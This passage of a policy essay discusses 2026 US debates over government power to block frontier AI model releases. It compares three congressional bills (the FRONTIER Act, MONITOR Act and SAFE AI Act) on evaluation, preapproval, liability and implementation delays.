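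The most serious objection is the danger of political abuse, which applies mainly to unwritten rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the voluntary programme an involuntary preapproval system in practice. The Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, says much the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of this criticism and give officials more secure authority than they have now.

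### The bills before Congress

In August a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy within 30 days and argued that evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework", according to Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

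- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

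Any of them would give the power to stop a release a much firmer basis than the June letter did. The SAFE AI Act would also provide the most information, because evaluators inside a company could see its unreleased models. The Commerce Department already promotes American technology exports, so the new regulator's independence would depend on how well the law protected its staff and decisions.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so they may lose the support of companies that want a single national rule. Universities turned against the recombinant DNA bill of 1977 for a similar reason, when it lost its limits on local rules. Delay is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.
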